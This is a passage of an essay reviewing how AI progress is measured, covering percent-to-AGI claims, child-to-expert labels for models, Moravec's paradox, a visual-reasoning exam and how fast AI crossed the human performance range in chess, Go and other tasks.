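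Veterans may have been harder to impress, or recent progress may have been faster than the average over their careers. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents did think progress was accelerating, which would greatly shorten the time remaining. A field that covers 10% of the distance in its first twenty years has 180 years to go at a steady pace, but about 16 if its pace doubles every five years throughout.

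In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) noted that the small fractions clashed with researchers' direct forecasts, which put human-level AI thirty or forty years away. She suggested that the question about fractions had perhaps gone to researchers in unusually slow fields or to unusually demanding ones. In the 2016 survey, direct forecasts and extrapolated fractions both gave a median of 2056. This agreement may be partly luck, because the extrapolated date depends heavily on the mix of newcomers and veterans.

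Hindsight is most useful for language. At a steady pace, Cardie's 20% left 80 years to go and Kautz's 10% left 180. Those extrapolations were badly wrong, since GPT-4.5 was passing for a person in conversation by 2025 and few of the language tasks that researchers studied in the early 1990s still look decades away. Cardie's 20% could still have been right, because the pace may have increased after she gave it. We can't tell whether the fraction was wrong or the pace changed without the scale that the question assumed.

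The best-known recent figure has the same problem. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, estimated in August 2026 that the company had completed 80% of the path to AGI. *OpenAI押注Astra*, 董's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, took the estimate from Time magazine's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). Brockman had given the same figure in court that May, according to Lopatto (2026). If the path began when OpenAI was founded, in December 2015, Hanson's method would put its end in the spring of 2029. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Time that the company would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Eight days after the Time article, according to Fried, OpenAI was welcoming people to "the AGI era". These statements could all be consistent if progress is accelerating sharply, or if the executives have different endpoints in mind.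 Without a stated start, endpoint and scale, the 80% is best read as Chen's opinion that OpenAI is most of the way there. That opinion is still some evidence, because he has seen unreleased models, but he is also an executive with a product to launch.

OpenAI could have given "80% of the way" a definite meaning by tying it to the definition of AGI in its charter. If AGI has to outperform people at 50% of economically valuable work, measured by value, then "80% of the way" would mean outperforming them at 40%. That share has a true zero and equal steps, though it would not measure how hard the remaining work is to automate.

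### Partial systems may not look partial

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, argued that a good scale might be impossible to find because of how general intelligence works. Researchers could propose reasonable tests for human-level AGI, such as getting a robot through university, but nobody had a convincing test for being 25% or 50% of the way there. For every proposed test of partial progress, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen or answering questions about a story, some researchers thought only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others expected that a narrow program built for the test could too.

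In their explanation, Goertzel and Wigmore suppose that human-level AI needs, say, ten components working together. With eight of them the system is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. They also suppose that for any single task, a simpler special-purpose program beats the six-component system. A project could then have 60% of its components and still perform close to zero, and every intermediate test would favour programs that do not lead to human-level AI. They presented this as a plausible hypothesis and said they had not proved it.

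The first half of the hypothesis has held up poorly, at least for language models. They became useful long before anyone thought they matched people, and they improved on many tasks at once. The second half has held up better. Developers can still raise a score by training for the test, and people still argue about whether a system with a high score has the general ability. In the discussion under the essay, Russell Wallace suggested combining many different tests, which makes it harder to game any one of them. Goertzel replied that the ranking of systems would then depend on how much weight each test got. He was right, but a model that improves on nearly every test has improved under nearly any weighting. A broad set of tests can therefore show which system is ahead much more reliably than it can show what fraction of the way to human level a system has come.

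### What rough judgements can do

People can compare the sizes of some advances. Order alone is enough when one advance contains the other. Progress from 2020 to 2026 was greater than progress from 2025 to 2026, provided that AI did not get worse in between. People can often compare two gaps even when neither contains the other. The forum post gives the example of democracy, which has no agreed unit. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is plainly much bigger than the first.

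Judgements like this can be evidence against a proposed scale. If ability were directly proportional to METR's time horizons, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous AI progress combined, which the post gives as a reason to reject that reading. The argument is persuasive but not decisive, because our sense of distance could be wrong. Our eyes and ears respond roughly to the logarithm of light and sound intensity, and the post allows that our impressions of ability might be compressed in the same way.

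The post also expresses hope that AI measurement might mature as thermometry did. Early thermometers had floors and ceilings, because mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people wanted to measure. The two liquids also expand slightly unevenly, so thermometers that agreed at two fixed points could disagree in between. Scientists had no true temperature to check them against. They slowly improved the instruments and the theory together, until temperature had a definition that didn't depend on any particular liquid. Unlike psychologists testing people, AI researchers can reset a model and test it again without fatigue affecting the results, or remove part of it to see what changes.

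The post is not very confident that this will happen, for reasons that seem good. People broadly agreed about what was hotter before they had thermometers, but they disagree a lot about how capable AI is. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave nearly the same readings, while the main measures of AI progress have differently shaped curves. Even revising a single measure can change its scale. Costa found that for seven models measured on two versions of METR's task collection, a gap of one doubling on the old version was about 1.2 doublings on the new one. In the meantime, the post recommends arguing about specific effects in their own units, such as the number of security incidents for the risk of cyberattack. It regards economic measures as the least bad summary of AI in general.

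Thermometry also had fixed points, such as the boiling point of pure water, which is the same in every laboratory at a given pressure. Levels of human performance are the obvious candidates for fixed points in AI, but the score of "a school pupil" or "an expert" depends on who sits the test.

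## The child-to-expert scale

The most popular way to use people as reference points is to rank AI systems by the age or education of the person they supposedly match, such as a preschooler, a school pupil, a graduate or a leading scientist. An animal version extends the ranking below children to animals such as cats and insects. People can understand these labels without knowing anything about benchmarks, which is probably why AI companies like them.

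### Three versions of the same scale

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. At a briefing before the launch, Sam Altman said that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student, while GPT-5 was the first model to feel like a PhD-level expert in any topic (BBC, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) promised "expert-level intelligence" for everyone. A month before the launch, Elon Musk had called his company's chatbot, Grok, "better than PhD level in everything".

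Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the scale in a June 2024 interview reported by Digital Trends. She put GPT-3 perhaps at a toddler's level and GPT-4 at a smart high-schooler's, and expected "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks" within a couple of years. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential chart that started with GPT-2 as a preschooler. It appeared in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his *Situational Awareness*.

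| Model | Murati, 2024 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Altman, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (2019) | – | Preschooler | – |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Toddler | Elementary school pupil | High school student |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Smart high-schooler | Smart high-schooler | College student |
| GPT-5 (2025) | – | – | PhD-level expert |

The three agree on the order of the models but not on the ages they match. They place GPT-3 anywhere from a toddler to a high school student, a difference of a dozen years or more. Murati put it below the level Aschenbrenner gave GPT-2, a weaker model. None of them had tested the models against children. Altman was describing how a conversation felt, and Aschenbrenner asked what would have been impressive coming from a child of a given age. For example, GPT-2 could sometimes write a semi-coherent story, which would be impressive for a preschooler, though it could barely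 count to five. Aschenbrenner called the comparison "highly imperfect" but thought it informative.

Aschenbrenner also used the scale to forecast another jump, as large as the one from preschooler to smart high-schooler, by the end of 2027. He thought this could produce models as smart as people with PhDs and able to do the work of an AI researcher. Many people found the forecast extreme at the time, but it looks much less so in December 2026. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. But Aschenbrenner relied mainly on trends in computing power and algorithms, so his forecast's success so far is only weak evidence that the scale's labels are accurate.

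Used in full, the scale makes four assumptions:

1. Machines gain abilities in the order that people do.
2. A single dimension captures those abilities, so that people, animals and machines can all go on one line.
3. The steps between the labels are comparable in size.
4. A machine that matches a person on the tested ability has that person's other abilities too.

Altman's remark doesn't depend on the scale's steps being similar in size, but Aschenbrenner's forecast does. Almost every use of the scale assumes that an AI that matches a person on the tested ability also has that person's other abilities. Otherwise there would be little reason to mention a person.

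### Do abilities arrive in the human order?

Children learn to see, grasp and walk long before they learn algebra, while computers gained these abilities in roughly the reverse order. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard and perhaps impossible to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old (quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*). This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. For example, computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s (Erdil 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*).

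Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement, but very little time to improve abstract reasoning. Erdil refines this by pointing out that the human genome is far too small to store the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution can't have encoded our skills directly. It could only have improved the brain's design and its way of learning, and it would have done this most for skills that are both ancient and important for survival. Nearly everyone is good at those skills, and we tend to call a task easy when people differ little in how well they do it. We call mathematics hard partly because the best mathematicians are so much better than the rest of us.

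In December 2024 Erdil used this argument to predict that AI would automate work such as software engineering, writing novels and the abstract parts of mathematics and science before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. The record in mathematics since then fits his prediction well, but it also fits the simpler explanation that models are easier to train where software can check the answers. Novels would be a better test, since no program can check whether a novel is good.

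Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who wrote the fact check, argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare their difficulty for people and for AI. AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, because those are the interesting ones. They give little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. If we look only at the mismatches, human and machine difficulty will seem to be opposed. Narayanan also points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, until a breakthrough around 2012 sharply improved object recognition.

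These are good objections to treating the paradox as a law, but they don't justify using the child-to-expert scale. Adding tic-tac-toe and predicting stock prices might well show that human and machine difficulty are correlated overall. But people use the scale to judge what a new model can do, mostly on tasks between those extremes, where the order is unreliable.

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested the order directly, using 1,503 questions about images and videos. The questions covered 12 abilities that children acquire at different stages. An early one is object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. A question might show a ball disappearing under one of several cups, which then change places, and ask where the ball is. Later abilities include working out what somebody intends or how a mechanism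 works. People did well on abilities from every stage, but the 230 models did significantly worse on the early abilities than on the later ones. Larger models were better at the later abilities, but size helped much less with the early ones, and sometimes not at all.

Models that did well on a later ability were also no more likely to do well on the early abilities that support it in children. This directly contradicts the order in which humans develop these abilities. But the models are now old, and most were open models much smaller than the leading ones of their day, so the size of the deficit is weak evidence about current systems.

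### What Humanity's First Exam adds

Kelly and colleagues provide much newer evidence in Humanity's First Exam. They collected social media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. A question went forward only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to require no expertise, and failing it had to look absurd for a model with such impressive abilities elsewhere. Four people then tried each question using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of them got it right, and dropped many more that were ambiguous or had other flaws. That left 136 questions, and adding three close variants of each brought the total to 544.

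The five best models, which got 96% to 98% right on a single try, averaged about 86% under the strict rule that all 16 answers in a group must be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers. More time to reason helped much less with pictures than with symbols. With its reasoning effort turned down, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a strict score 42 percentage points lower on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3 points lower on visual ones.

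People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and algorithmic ones, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but the models almost always got those questions right.

The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions may exaggerate this reversal. They kept only questions that some model had got wrong at least once. Models are good at logic, so a logic question that one gets wrong is probably tricky, and people get tricky questions wrong too. A question about a picture could be much plainer and a model might still get it wrong. The result is good evidence that models are relatively weak at vision, but weak evidence that tasks that are harder for people are generally easier for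 models.

The exam also doesn't show that AI lacks the abilities of a child. The human testers got about 91% of the original questions right, so the best models were more accurate on a single try than a typical tester. The testers made familiar kinds of mistakes. For example, when asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. We also don't know whether people would do better under the strict rule, because Kelly and colleagues asked each person only once and only about the original version. If a person's errors were random, someone who is right 91% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about one time in five. People would probably do better than that on close variants of a question they had understood, but beating 86% would take a lot of care.

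The exam is therefore much stronger evidence that models don't acquire abilities in the human order than that current models lack these abilities. Models could do research mathematics before they could reliably count mugs, but the best ones now count mugs correctly most of the time, so part of the remaining problem is reliability. The exam also covers only half of Moravec's observation, because answering questions about still pictures involves no movement.

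### One line for people, animals and machines

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking all minds on a single scale. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Any single score would then depend on the weight given to each goal and environment, as with Majumdar's averages, and there are many reasonable ways to choose those weights.

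Animals show why it is hard to rank minds on a single scale. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, and it would be unfair to judge dolphins in our environment instead of theirs. In the comments on a 2025 LessWrong post, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, one reader asked where a chimpanzee should go. Presumably it would go below a human, but it would probably beat an athletic man at planning a safe route through the treetops, which is a mental task as well as a physical one. The same reader mentioned bees, which can reportedly count to four or five and so outdo some very young children. Calling a language model "cat-level" has the same problem. The model writes better than a cat but can't catch a mouse, so whether it ranks above or below the cat depends on which ability we care about.

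A single line does work when one system is at least as good as another at everything, because their order is then the same however abilities are weighted. This is roughly true of GPT-2 and GPT-4, which explains how Murati, Aschenbrenner and Altman could agree on the order of the models while disagreeing about their levels. It isn't true of GPT-4 and a high school student. Each was far better than the other at some things, so the scale is much less reliable for comparing models with people than for ranking models, which it does fairly well.

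Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a silly mistake doesn't show that an AI system lacks high general intelligence, and that an excellent score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has broad ability. If machines have an unfamiliar mixture of abilities, even a very capable one will sometimes fail at things that look obvious to us. IQ tests may predict other abilities in people, but that doesn't mean they do so in machines.

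### The size of the steps

Murati compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, a gap of about 15 years. Altman compared the same two models to a high school student and a college student, a gap of about four years. The gaps differ too much for years of childhood or schooling to measure how much the models improved, so the labels can at best rank the models.

Aschenbrenner measured the steps in a way that didn't depend on age. Situational Awareness cites estimates that training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³, and GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. The first step multiplied the computation by about 75 and the second by between 27 and 133, so the two ratios are plausibly equal. He then added the effect of better algorithms, which let developers get the same performance from less computation. He expected this combined quantity to grow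 about another 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, which he took to be worth another jump of the same size.

That gives "size" a definite meaning, but it refers to what went into the models. Each multiplication of computing power may add the same amount of ability, or later ones may add much more or less. The labels don't settle this, because nobody knows whether the distance from preschooler to high-schooler equals the distance from high-schooler to leading scientist. Someone could accept all of Aschenbrenner's figures for computing power and still not know how capable the next model would be.

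### What else people expect from a PhD

We expect someone with a PhD to do more than answer hard questions. Claus Wilke, a biologist quoted by FlowingData, a blog about data and statistics, criticizes "PhD-level" AI on this basis. He grants that models have the persistence a doctorate takes, provided somebody pays for the computing, and says that a doctorate doesn't require exceptional intelligence. But he thinks models can't reason, reflect on their own thinking or keep improving an accurate picture of their research topic over time. Above all, he says, a doctoral student has to deal with situations that few people have met or written about. FlowingData adds that most users would rather have a diligent intern than a PhD-level assistant, which would answer a question with more questions and deliver something uncertain after five to seven years.

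Part of Wilke's criticism, that models can't reason or work beyond existing knowledge, is hard to maintain now that they have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and have produced hundreds of new mathematical results. The Infinitesimal's *Thoughts on AI in academia* adds evidence from statistical genetics. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on nine projects from a list of ideas suitable for new doctoral students, describing each much as one would to a colleague who knew the area, and concluded that models "can now mimic PhD-level capabilities".

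But he had thought of the projects himself, and each prompt specified the quantity to estimate. A large part of a doctorate is choosing a question worth several years of work and noticing in the second year that it was the wrong one, and none of the nine projects tested that. So Wilke probably underestimated what models can do, but was right that the label implies much more than anyone has measured.

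The LessWrong post makes the same complaint about everyday abilities. Its author asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401. The same model could write computer code and use dozens of languages, but needed hundreds of hours to finish a Pokémon game. The author could not imagine any upbringing that would produce a person like this, and concluded that people and AI can't be measured on the same one-dimensional scale.

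Several readers defended the models. One said the word-count task is harder than it looks, because language models process text in chunks that don't correspond neatly to words. A person might find it about as hard to speak until they had said exactly 269 words beginning with T. Another reported that o3, an OpenAI model released the day after the post, got the 269 words right, and thought examples of silly mistakes were getting much harder to find. Someone quoted Turing's 1950 remark that people give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased when a machine does.

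The replies are more persuasive about the particular failures than about the scale. Anybody who had concluded from the 401 words that language models would never count properly would have been wrong within a day. But the author replied that the surprising thing was how sharply the models' abilities dropped off from one task to the next, and joked that AI would soon be superhuman at group theory while only moderately good at ordering pizza. That is close to the position in late 2026. A new model may fix any given failure, but until somebody tests it, its ability to write code is still weak evidence that it can count words.

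Aschenbrenner accepted that GPT-4 was uneven, but thought that the raw intelligence was mostly there and that most of its limitations came from obvious handicaps, such as having no tools and no chance to work through a problem before answering. He was right that removing such handicaps would help a lot. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8% under their strict rule when it answered without reasoning first, and 45% when it reasoned at length. But the argument also turns "smart high-schooler" from a description of GPT-4 into a forecast about a better version of it, which is very hard to refute because any failure could be due to a handicap that somebody will remove later.

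Despite the label, GPT-2 could not grow up to become a scientist as a preschooler can, because it stopped learning when its training ended.

### In defence of the scale

The best argument for the scale is that it described real progress. GPT-2 was barely better at summarizing an article than a program that picked three sentences at random. GPT-3 could correct grammar and do very basic arithmetic. GPT-4 scored above the vast majority of high school students on many of their exams. On MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics competitions, the best models' scores rose from about 5% in 2021 to 50% a year later and over 90% by 2024. A layperson who knew only the sequence "preschooler, pupil, smart high-schooler" would have had a better idea of where AI was going than many experts did. Situational Awareness notes that machine learning researchers had predicted very little progress on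 MATH.

Some of the LessWrong readers made a related argument about long-term trends. One expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If so, the period in which no single label fits would be short on a chart covering several decades, and a single line would be a tolerable simplification. This is reasonable for a chart meant to warn that AI may overtake people soon, but it doesn't help anyone who has to make decisions during those five years. The post's author still thought a single line was a poor way to describe the trend.

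The scale was less informative about GPT-5. "College student to PhD" suggests a large change that every user would notice. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 outperformed the company's other models on tasks from more than 40 occupations, so the model had improved. But the BBC's AI correspondent, who tried GPT-5 before its release, found it much like using the older chatbot and called it more an evolution than a revolution. Both could be right, since everyday requests may not show how much more a model can do.

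Murati's phrase, "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks", is the most defensible of the labels, though she would still have had to say which tasks. It is nearly as easy to understand as Altman's "any topic", and it doesn't imply that a system with an expert's exam score also has an expert's other abilities.

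## How wide the human range is

The child-to-expert scale leaves a lot of room between an ordinary person and a leading scientist. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, argued that there is hardly any room between them. The disagreement is about the width of the human range, the span of performance from the weakest or untrained people to the best in the world. If AI can cross that range in a few days, people will get almost no warning between the first system that seems mediocre and the first that outdoes everyone, but they will get plenty if crossing it takes decades.

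### Einstein next to the village idiot

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky contrasted two charts of intelligence. The everyday chart is a line running from the "village idiot" to Einstein. On the chart he preferred, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. He argued that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments to the same basic brain design. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed when he saw the chart at a conference in 2006, telling Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

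Yudkowsky was making a claim about possible minds. He thought that there is a vast range above Einstein, and that people are close together compared with their distance from a chimpanzee. It is easy to believe that minds could go far beyond Einstein's, since there is no reason to think evolution stopped at the limit of what is possible. But how close together people are depends on the unit, and Yudkowsky didn't define his, which he called "brain-design-distance". A reader on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A measure based only on which parts a brain has would therefore put mice close to Einstein too.

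It was natural to read Yudkowsky's chart as a forecast of how fast AI would improve, although he wrote nothing about that in the essay. He often drew the chart in lectures about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human level. In a debate with Robin Hanson, he also predicted a jump in AI capability that would take weeks or hours.

### From similar brains to fast progress

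Scott Alexander spelled out that forecast in 2017, in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. Suppose AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. For all we know, it could match an average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein the next day. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Human brains are nearly alike in design.
2. A small difference in design means a small difference in ability.
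3. A small difference in ability takes little time to develop.
4. So AI will cross the human range quickly.

Whether human brains are nearly alike depends on what we measure. In one sample of 46 men that Alexander cites, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. Chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500, so the smallest brain in the sample was 550 cubic centimetres larger than the largest chimpanzee brain. By volume, the human range is nearly as wide as the gap between humans and chimpanzees, although volume is a poor guide to intelligence.

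The inference from similar brain designs to similar abilities is even weaker. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives harmful mutations as a reason. Each generation brings new ones, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so everyone carries some. If many of them affect the brain, people will differ in ability because they have different faults in the same basic design, just as engines of the same design can differ because one has a broken part. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person often has much the same brain architecture as a healthy person.

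This argument doesn't show that AI will cross the human range slowly. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, however hard or easy it is to build a better one. AI Impacts concludes that we should expect people to vary a lot whether or not intelligence is hard to improve, so the variation is weak evidence about the pace of AI in either direction.

People vary a lot on many tasks. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley in which a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones. In one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most of these people were good enough to be in the field, so the spread across everyone would be wider. But a large ratio in output doesn't require a large difference in any one ability. If a scientist's output is the product of eight skills, such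 as choosing problems and writing up results, someone who is a third better at each will produce ten times as much.

Comparisons that include animals are more relevant to the chart. A participant in the online discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* found a study of how many trials it takes to learn to pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The gap is 550 trials between chimpanzees and young children, and 622 between young children and the best humans. These gaps look much more like Hofstadter's chart than Yudkowsky's, though young children are a very low starting point for the human range, and this is only one task.

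AI could still cross a wide range quickly. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that near Einstein's level, small changes in a brain greatly increase what a person can achieve. If developers can also make small design changes quickly, AI would cross the range quickly even if people's abilities are far apart. But AI developers don't start from a village idiot's brain. A few genetic differences may separate two people, but engineers working on a program with a completely different design can't copy those differences and may need years to get the same improvement.

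### Alexander's other explanations

Alexander didn't think mutations were enough to explain how wide the human range is. Even if everyone carries different harmful mutations, he would still have expected the difference between a mouse and an average person to be much larger than the difference between an average person and Einstein. He considered three other explanations.

The brain may be purpose-built for things other than arithmetic and chess. It does demanding calculations whenever we catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander imagines a child with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is extremely slow however fast the computer is. Most people may play chess in this roundabout way, while masters use more of the brain's real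 power. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, bob_unwin9, had made a similar distinction, suggesting that Einstein and the village idiot may be close in the abilities all humans share, such as language and understanding other people, but far apart in deliberate reasoning.

If this explanation is right, people should vary much less at tasks that evolution prepared us for. Alexander's counterexample was driving, which relies on seeing and moving. In 2017, self-driving cars seemed to have stalled at a level between the worst human drivers and the best.

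Another possibility is that AI is rarely at human level in any strict sense. Self-driving cars had better reflexes than people but handled ice worse, and the average of these abilities happened to fall within the human range. Alexander accepted this but was surprised that the average fell there so often.

He thought the explanation that best fitted the data was that humans are so far beyond other animals that even small relative differences between people are large in absolute terms. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some scale of intelligence, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that reached chimpanzee level in five years and continued at the same pace would pass the village idiot after twelve and a half years and Einstein after fifty, so it would be within the human range for three-quarters of that time.

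The numbers are invented, and real ones don't settle whether chimpanzees are closer to mice or to humans. The encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with what is normal for an animal's body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Chimpanzees are closer to humans if we compare ratios (3 against 5), but closer to mice if we compare differences (2 against 5). Comparisons of benchmark gains have the same problem. Alexander also noted that if evolution made humans so much more intelligent than chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

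### How long the crossings took

AI has already crossed much or all of the human range on some tasks, which allows a more direct test. AI Impacts gave figures for chess and Go in its older article, and in 2020 it published a set of histories, including *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* and companion pieces on Go, English draughts, StarCraft and ImageNet (a large collection of labelled pictures). The poker figure comes from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by the same question.

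| Task | From | To | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 1300 Elo, a below-average player | 2800 Elo, a world champion | About 40 |
| Go | Beginner | Most of the way to top professional | About 25 |
| English draughts (checkers) | Beginner | Better than the best human | About 38, at least 33 |
| Limit Texas hold 'em poker | Better than average | Unbeatable | 18 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 21 |
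| ImageNet picture labelling | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

Elo is a rating system in which the gap between two players predicts their results. With a gap of D points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A gap of 400 points therefore means an expected score of 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1. The 1,500-point gap in the table means odds of about 5,600 to 1.

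The length of a crossing depends on where it starts. The later chess history begins with a 1957 program rated about 800 and ends in 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded that of any human. That is 49 years, although the source for the 1957 rating is weak. Grace similarly puts the whole crossing in Go at more than 30 years, from before 1987 to 2017. Chess programs kept improving after 2006, reaching 3558 by July 2020, when the highest rating any human had achieved was 2882. They gained roughly 43 points a year on the way to the human record and 47 a year afterwards. Chess therefore had plenty of room above the best human, as Yudkowsky's chart implies, but nothing suggests that programs improved unusually fast within the human range.

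The StarCraft figure overstates the machines' ability at both ends. The game's original computer opponent had information that a normal player would not. At the other end, Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players, but probably 50 to 100 people were still better. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, broadly agrees with critics who said that AlphaStar's earlier wins against professionals came from controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person can.

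ImageNet is the exception, and it fits Yudkowsky's chart. AI took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. In chess, the first complete program could already play like a human beginner. We should expect this difference if evolution refined our vision but not our ability to play chess. But the human baselines for ImageNet come from very few people. The "untrained" level is the median of five people, who were right 74% to 89% of the time, and the "trained" level is one person who had practised on several hundred pictures. Nobody knows how well a really talented labeller could do.

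Five of the six tasks are games, three of them board games, which AI Impacts acknowledges as a limitation of its evidence. A commenter on Alexander's post, alexsloat, suggested a further bias, which is that people arrange contests between humans and computers only where either could win, so nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets. Tasks on which computers overtook people almost at once, such as arithmetic, therefore tend to be missing from the evidence.

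Progress in chess may also have been slow because of how programs played. Another commenter, cnq7, pointed out that early programs searched every possible sequence of moves to a given depth. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 35 times as much computation, or five doublings of computing power. Exponential growth in hardware therefore increases depth only at a steady rate. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts put the gain for chess programs at 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware. If all the improvement had come from hardware, going from 1300 to 2800 Elo would have taken 25 to 50 doublings.

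Grace estimated that a human brain might gain more like 300 Elo points per doubling in size, which would cut the number of doublings to five. The estimate is very rough. Brain size correlates with intelligence at about a third, and doubling it would be a change of about seven standard deviations, which suggests a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence. One author had guessed that this gain was worth 300 Elo points. Grace called each of these steps problematic, and a correlation among normal brains may be a poor guide to a brain twice the size. But the estimate shows how a better design could cross the same range much faster.

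This happened in Go. As of September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. A later DeepMind program, AlphaZero, went from random play to superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. The decades in the table therefore include both the time researchers spent finding a good method and the time that method took to cross the human range, and a forecast about AI in general has to allow for both.

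### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 a Twitter user, julianboolean_, wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He later confirmed that he meant the time AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He did not withdraw his claim about the space above Einstein.

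In his own defense, he also wrote that the crossing took less than 7% of "AI's 75-year journey", or about five years. He added that AI had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

Five years is short compared with the 49 that chess took, but far longer than the single day in Alexander's example or the weeks or hours in the debate with Hanson. For anyone preparing for powerful AI, this difference matters more than the share of AI's history that five years takes up. Five years, unlike a week, is long enough for a government to pass a law and see how it works, and for researchers to study several generations of weaker systems before a stronger one arrives.

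The five years also covered only the crossing so far, since few people in 2025 thought that AI had reached Einstein's level across the board. If the crossing began with GPT-4o, as Yudkowsky suggested it might have, only about a year had passed. The concession therefore shows that the fastest version of the forecast failed, but not how long the full crossing takes.

### Whether language models are a fair test

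Several people defended some version of the chart by arguing that language models are an unusual case. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, thought the slow part came from learning by imitation. A single training run takes a network from random output to something roughly human in months. Developers can collect ordinary human writing from the internet, but there is no comparable supply of writing by geniuses, so further progress needs new research at every step. The 2023 essay *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (to "foom" is to improve explosively) had similarly argued that a model trained on human text will simulate humans extremely accurately but won't simulate anything superhuman.

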